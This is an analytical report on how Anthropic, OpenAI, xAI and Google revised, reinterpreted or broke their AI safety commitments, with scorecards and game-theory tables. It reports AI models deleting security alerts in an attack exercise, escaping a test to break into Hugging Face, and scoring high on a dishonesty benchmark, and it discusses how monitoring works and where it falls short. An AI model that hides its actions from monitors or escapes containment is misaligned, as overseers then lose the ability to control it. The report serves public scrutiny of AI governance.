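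Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also removed the language about pausing. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

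The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. There, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to resist theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against their own most privileged employees, including the chief executive. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse central records of its AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly.

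A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for this work. Anthropic says that the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will grade its progress and try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. By 2 April it had achieved two of them, both of which were early steps. It had launched the security research projects and finished an internal report on how its data retention policies could better support its safeguards.

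Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models it has released and some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks. Outside review is required only under narrow conditions. The reports must distinguish total risk from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must say so, compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report.

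Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards, according to Williams and Freund, but did not lower the ones it already had. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The appendix contains no promise for the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a less careful competitor is close behind.

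### Four revisions in five months

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addressed part of that gap. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix did not cover. The company described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. The commitment is easy to keep, because Anthropic can meet it by considering a pause and deciding against it.

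Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This gave some authority to people who do not run the company.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it "significantly" helped teams, such as moderately funded groups with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must replace an expert whom only a few hundred people in the world could match, but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19's. A model might therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, so it is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

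The threshold for automated research changed in both April and July. Under version 3.1, a model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Alternatively, Anthropic would look for progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, version 3.4 made this second test harder to meet by requiring that progress also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help.

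Suppose chips have become scarce, and AI progress that once ran at 10 units a year would have slowed to 5 without AI systems doing research. With their help it stays at 10. That is double the rate without them, so under version 3.1 the model could cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might simply continue. That fairly describes one danger, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half its progress, and dependence brings other risks, such as unnoticed sabotage. Although the policy has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, Anthropic promises only to report on the models, its monitoring and the level of risk when that threshold is reached.

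The research threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. The appendix's two promises to delay and the automatic outside review apply only to such models, so Anthropic postpones all of these duties each time it raises the threshold. Anthropic has published every change and explained that the threshold has proved difficult to define.

Version 3.4 still contains no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions never made them a formal category but did list them as a capability under active assessment. Anthropic removed that reference in February. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. In August, OpenAI warned that a model might have reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, its first such warning for any danger.

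### Was the pause ever a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has defended it at length. He believes the old policy did some good. The ASL-3 standard was an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable. To meet it, many departments had to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without a written requirement.

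Anthropic's leaders thought a model might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and staff generally read the policy as requiring protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much, and he did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

A pause rule therefore put pressure on the people assessing the models, because a finding of high rather than low risk might stop the company for years, and the evidence was often unclear enough to support either finding. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the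 time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky argued that assessors could describe danger more honestly if admitting it did not trigger a consequence the company considered unreasonable.

This is a problem with any rule that lets a company judge itself, but companies do not always give in to the pressure. In 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. It could afford them, which probably made the decision easier. Removing the consequence is only one solution. A company could keep it and let someone without a stake in the launch judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

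Karnofsky's other main argument is that no leading company would stop for long because of a voluntary policy, and that it is better to admit this. He expects a company that paused alone today to look alarmist and to help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a future pause, but he does not trust anyone to write down in advance when one would be wise.

The critics object mainly that Anthropic let people believe the policy was binding. One recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said it tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another said people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. Several asked what a commitment was worth if the company could remove it when it became inconvenient.

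Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to a first attempt at a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He said revising the policy had not been easy, since he had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared. But he wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

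The critics' recollections are hard to check, but the documents partly support them. Version 2.2 has an unqualified promise in its opening summary and the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund likewise conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

Their verdict is mixed. They first reacted badly to the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but a report admitting high risk will not draw the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports and roadmap. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before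 releasing models above a certain level of ability.

They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise and explaining why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the Risk Reports, especially those on internal models, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

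How much the public lost in the rewrite depends on whether the old promise would have had any effect. If Anthropic would never have paused, the public lost little except a false assurance. If the promise gave the company's safety staff even a moderate chance of delaying a dangerous model, the public lost that chance and received better information in return. Anthropic made the change before any model had officially crossed the higher thresholds, and it explained the faults it saw in the old policy. But the new policy requires more disclosure and less restraint.

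### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The April 2025 version added a clause on competitors that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The 2024 version of Anthropic's clause, by contrast, would have let the company act on a forecast.

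OpenAI attached three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is weak. If the competitor's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could reduce its own figure to 21% and still meet it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

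Judging overall risk this way is another use of marginal risk, which measures the difference one company's decision makes but is a poor guide to whether the world is safe. Suppose one company's unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a disaster each year. A second company's unprotected model might add only a tenth of a percentage point, because most attackers who want such help already have it. The second company can truthfully call its marginal risk small. But if ten companies in turn each add that much, the total risk doubles to 2%, and none of the ten could reduce it much by restoring only its own safeguards.

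OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training.

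No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, formally classified the model as Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines and mentioned that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards from training to release. OpenAI (2026), a separate document on legal compliance published in May, said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's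 approach.

Anthropic's recommendations have moved the same way, from lists of required controls to "strong arguments" for safety. An argument can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list. But an outsider can check whether a company installed a control, whereas people may reasonably disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

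### Why a company might not pause alone

Game theory can model the collective-action problem as two companies, A and B, each choosing whether to pause or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. A promise by A to pause unconditionally doesn't help, because B then races and A gets 0.

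Now suppose that racing carries a penalty of 2. Racing against a company that pauses yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pausing. Racing against another racer yields −1, which is less than the 0 from pausing. Pausing is now the better choice in both cases, but only if the penalty is reliable. Without the penalty, a company gains 1 by racing, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1. If a company thinks it will escape the penalty half the time or more, a penalty of 2 is not enough.

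A conditional promise could also work. If A will pause exactly when B does, B has to choose between pausing together for a payoff of 3 and racing together for a payoff of 1. B should pause if it believes the promise and A can see what B is doing in time to respond. Anthropic's promise to match the safeguards of careful competitors has some of this logic, but Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the condition applies.

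The payoffs might also be wrong. Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma does not describe the industry today, because some companies just behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Suppose such a company values a joint pause at 1 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, it would still race when the other company pauses, because it would get 2 by racing and only 1 by pausing. Only a penalty greater than 3 would make pausing its better choice in every case.

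The value of 1 for racing together could instead be too high. If racing together might end in catastrophe, its value could be −1, even without a penalty. A company that expected its competitor to race would then do better to pause and take 0, so racing would no longer be the best choice whatever the other did. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause therefore depends on a judgement that it does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it. The company has a financial interest in that judgement, which is a reason for others to examine it but does not make it wrong.

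OpenAI now describes the problem in similar terms. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading developers and for government measures that change their incentives and make it easier to monitor them. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a later proposal for common limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

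## How often companies have kept their promises

Nobody knows what share of their safety promises AI companies keep. Many promises are too vague to score, and companies publish too little about their conduct to check the rest. The most careful count covers the 2023 White House pledge and found public evidence that sixteen companies had done about half of what they promised. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel graded nine companies on a wider range of conduct and gave none more than a C+. Disputes over particular models best show how promises fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because watchdogs look for breaches and rarely report promises that were kept.

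### Scores on the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues checked each of the sixteen signatories against thirty indicators, which meant 480 decisions. They counted only what a company had deliberately published by the end of 2024, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

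| Company | Indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% |
| Apple | 13% |

The study's overall average is 52% in the latest dated version, in conference proceedings from October 2025, and 53% in another version. The average for protecting model weights differs more, at 17% in the proceedings and 23% in the other version. Palantir's score explains that whole gap. One table shows Palantir meeting all three indicators on weights, but the average is 17% only if it meets none.

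The companies did far better on some commitments than on others. The weights figure below is the one from the proceedings.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
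| Protecting model weights | 17% |

To assess how companies protect model weights, Wang and colleagues looked for published security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls, and Anthropic described a programme against insider risk. Some of the zeros matter little because a few signatories hardly develop models of their own. But it is worrying that weight security received the lowest score, because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights also escapes most of the developer's other safeguards.

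The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the pledge better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence of the pledge's influence. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or a similar group that never signed.

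### What a disclosure score can miss

A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. Companies have a decent reason for some of this silence, since a full account of their defences would help a thief. That can't be the whole reason, because for each of the three indicators at least one company found something it could safely publish. Wang and colleagues may also have missed documents that companies had deleted or that were hard to find on their websites.

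Scores can also be too high. Half of the signatories made no image or audio models, so they received full credit for marking such content. That gave each of them four of the thirty possible points, or 13 percentage points, for a promise that did not apply to them. All sixteen earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum just by belonging to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

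The method also gave a company credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned its point on protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues chose this approach to treat companies consistently. They doubt whether commitments this vague mean much.

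Yes-or-no indicators also measure quality poorly. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported in 2024 that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can test for every danger on the list and still not give its testers enough time.

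Rewards for reporting flaws raise the same problem. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. He said OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. About six months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. Either the programme had changed or they applied an easier standard than Stein-Perlman did.

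OpenAI also earned the point for advancing safety research, seven months after it disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. The point was fair under the rules because OpenAI was still publishing safety research. But the evidence about the computing pledge came from people who had spoken to a reporter, a kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues had excluded from the start.

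Every indicator counts equally, so model weight security accounts for only three points of thirty. A company that neglected it completely could still score 90%. The individual rows are therefore more useful than the totals, particularly to anyone worried about one kind of harm.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

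The table compares the scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), on a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, 2025 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- |
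| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

The July 2026 edition appears to be the newest, since it was still the one on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were all found to have weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected that developers now exempt themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones.

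Yet all four companies scored slightly higher than they had a year earlier. Anthropic's score barely changed, although during that year it had dropped its promise to pause. The comparison is rough, because the indicators and the panel have changed a little, but it shows that the index measures much besides promise-keeping. A company can break or withdraw an important promise and make up the lost marks with better testing, more disclosure or a good whistleblowing policy.

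Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* objected to the graders. The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its fears, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. This probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or beyond human ability. A less worried panel might have graded that area more generously, but it would still have found that Anthropic publishes a detailed framework and DeepSeek publishes none. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

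Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights. It said its customers choose how to adapt and deploy the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is partly fair for indicators of how a company monitors its own service, since Mistral's customers often run the models themselves. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish one, and two years later the institute found none from either. This is a clearer breach than most of what the grades cover. Testing before release is also more important for developers that release weights, because they can't take the weights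 back.

Companies also lose marks for not answering the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, and they finished in the bottom four places. xAI had answered in earlier years, and its score fell by almost half from 2025 to 2026. The fall partly reflects missing information, but reviewers also failed xAI on current harms because of reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of real people, including children. The institute has to assume that companies that do answer are telling the truth, which it calls a significant limitation.

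### Rules ignored

Specific disputes avoid some of these problems because anyone can compare one promise with one act. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several disputes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has collected. The group made some of the accusations itself, so its account is partly an accuser's. Gallagher separates companies that ignored their rules from those that evaded or changed them.

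xAI's case is the simplest because the rule contained a number. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, according to Gallagher, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. A programmer also depends on such a model to say truthfully what it changed and whether the tests passed. xAI could reasonably have argued that MASK was the wrong test for a coding tool. But nothing in the rule, as Gallagher describes it, exempts coding models, and the company had published it only seven days earlier. On this account xAI broke its promise.

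xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the figure falls just inside the limit only if it measures dishonesty. Read that way, xAI kept its promise by one percentage point. The margin is too small to mean much. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, chance alone could move a result by about three points in either direction. And a model that lies almost half the time is not an honest one. If dishonesty at that rate is dangerous, complying with the rule did little to make anyone safer.

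The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about the framework as a whole. It found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI also produced the framework late. Its first draft in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and Gallagher dates the fuller version six months after the company's deadline under the Seoul commitments.

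The wording of OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge makes it harder to judge. If Fortune's sources are right about how little the Superalignment team received, and no other teams made up the difference, OpenAI did not keep the promise in any ordinary sense. It did not publicly withdraw the figure at the time or offer Fortune a more modest reading of it, so it seems more likely to have ignored the promise than reinterpreted it, though nobody outside the company can prove this.

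### Rules reinterpreted

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promised safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment" of any model with that rating. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that is good at hacking might use that skill against the company's own systems, so the promise covers use by OpenAI's staff as well as by customers.

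OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says at the start that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards". It later describes how OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through the standard tools. This monitoring worked after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. The company was therefore claiming that it did not need the full safeguards, without claiming to have them.

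OpenAI argued that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model rated High for cybersecurity also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that substitute tests and the company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, supported that conclusion.

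The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and therefore the California law that requires large developers to follow theirs. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode's founder sits on the panel of the AI Safety Index, so Encode and the Index are not entirely independent of each other.

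The framework's text mostly supports those who say that its cybersecurity rule requires safeguards against misalignment even for models without long-range autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the table column that explains the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and did not mention autonomy as a condition. Another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy separately. Its suggested response is a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is rated High in any category. The cybersecurity rule would add little to that if it also applied only to autonomous models.

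OpenAI's reading has some merit. Readers can reasonably infer a safeguard's purpose from the explanation of the risk next to it, and a model that soon loses track of what it is doing is less likely to sabotage a company. But OpenAI had ten months to correct the wording, and it explained what it meant only in the document that accompanied the release.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking, but rated it High because it could not rule the possibility out. For autonomy, it lacked a robust test and relied on substitutes, yet it counted the absence of evidence in favour of release. Had it applied the hacking standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

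The evidence on autonomy was mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks. In one exercise, the model was told to attack a simulated network. It set off security alerts, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar things without success. This shows the kind of skill that makes monitoring after the fact a weak defence, but it isn't evidence that the model would act against OpenAI, because it had been told to attack the network.

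OpenAI's argument became harder to make in July, when two of its later models broke into Hugging Face and reportedly worked independently for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now, Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. The July incident involved different models, so it does not prove that the February decision was wrong. But even OpenAI's reading would not excuse going without the safeguards once its models could plainly work alone for that long.

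Google's dispute is about what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

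When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the company said further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document much like a system card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

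The timing makes that inference plausible but doesn't prove it. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't prove it either, because extra thinking time can raise a score a great deal without any change to the underlying model. But Google's promise covered increases in performance, whatever caused them, and this increase was surely material. Google therefore had to run new evaluations even if its account of the model was true. Its first answer, that the old tests were enough, was a narrow reading of the rule. Its second was that it had run some new evaluations. The wording Gallagher quotes doesn't require Google to publish them, so it may have kept its promise, but outsiders had no results to check that answer against.

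### Rules changed

A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it before it applies to a model. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps eight, a rate of 80%. If it withdraws the other two before anyone can test them, its rate rises to 100% even though its conduct is the same. Any measure of compliance therefore needs a second figure showing how much the company still promises.

Although none of the four disputes is a clear case of this, the weakened pledges to pause come closest, including Anthropic's decision to drop its own. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that frontier AI depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who won't accept safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company that began with safety in mind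 would have to behave like any other to keep its funding. The weakened pledges fit both that prediction and Anthropic's own explanation, that pausing alone would have achieved little, so we can't tell from them which account is right.

OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.3-Codex falls between a reinterpretation and a change. The company told the public what it had meant and promised clearer wording in a future version of the framework. If OpenAI had amended the rule in January, the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege, and people would have known before the release that the company did not intend to apply the safeguards to this model.

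### What keeping these promises would have looked like

In each dispute, the company could have done something that would have left its critics with little to say.

| Promise | How the company could have kept it |
|---|---|
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | Hold Grok Code Fast 1 back until it scored under 50%. Or write an exception for coding models, with a substitute test, before seeing the score. |
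| OpenAI's computing pledge | State how much computing power 20% meant and by when, then publish each year how much went to the problem and which teams used it. |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Have safeguards that could stop a harmful action before staff used the model widely, and report on them. |
| Google's new evaluations | Name the model behind Deep Think on the day of the update and publish its test results. |

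Google's promise would have been the easiest to show it had kept, since the company says it had already done the extra tests. OpenAI's safeguards required real engineering, but by August the company had at least part of what was missing in February. That month it reported that it was monitoring Astra, its unreleased model, wherever the model acted as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity.

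## What companies did when a model reached their own safety limits

A safety framework starts to cost money when a model reaches one of its thresholds. This happened at Anthropic in May 2025 over biological and chemical weapons, and at OpenAI in August 2026 over cyberattacks. Both companies added expensive safeguards, and OpenAI also stopped some of its training and later cancelled a release. It is harder to say whether the written commitments caused these decisions, because the companies often faced other pressures to make them.

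### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but the company could no longer rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. Its policy at the time required the stricter safeguards in that case.

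The safeguards covered misuse and theft. Classifiers, smaller models that read conversations as they happen, blocked help with the most dangerous weapons. Anthropic protected the model weights with more than a hundred security controls, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

The threshold did not stop the launch, and the total burden it imposed isn't public. In a test that Anthropic's researchers published earlier in 2025, a version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The figures for the version Anthropic deployed may be higher or lower.

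The written policy explains this decision fairly well, since no public disaster had forced Anthropic to act and no law required it to. Karnofsky credits the written requirement for the protection. He works at Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but the security controls are evidence for his view because customers can't see them, which makes them a poor way to improve the company's reputation. Anthropic might well have added some kind of filter even without the policy.

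### OpenAI's August announcement

OpenAI's decisions are harder to explain because they followed an incident in July 2026, when two of its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

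On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It acted earlier than the policy required, since it had not yet established that the model was Critical, but it stopped less work than the policy seems to require. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the safeguards when it announced the new controls, which would have ended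 the required halt the same day.

By 18 August, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, the company expects them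 to pause the activity.

This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, or about 20 chips for every 100 running monitored models. That is a sixth of the combined 120 chips, and a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing because the company does not monitor everything it runs. Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high, though the monitoring is still a large continuing expense. The 20% figure is better defined than OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power, because the company specifies what the 20% is measured against.

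### The release of a Critical model

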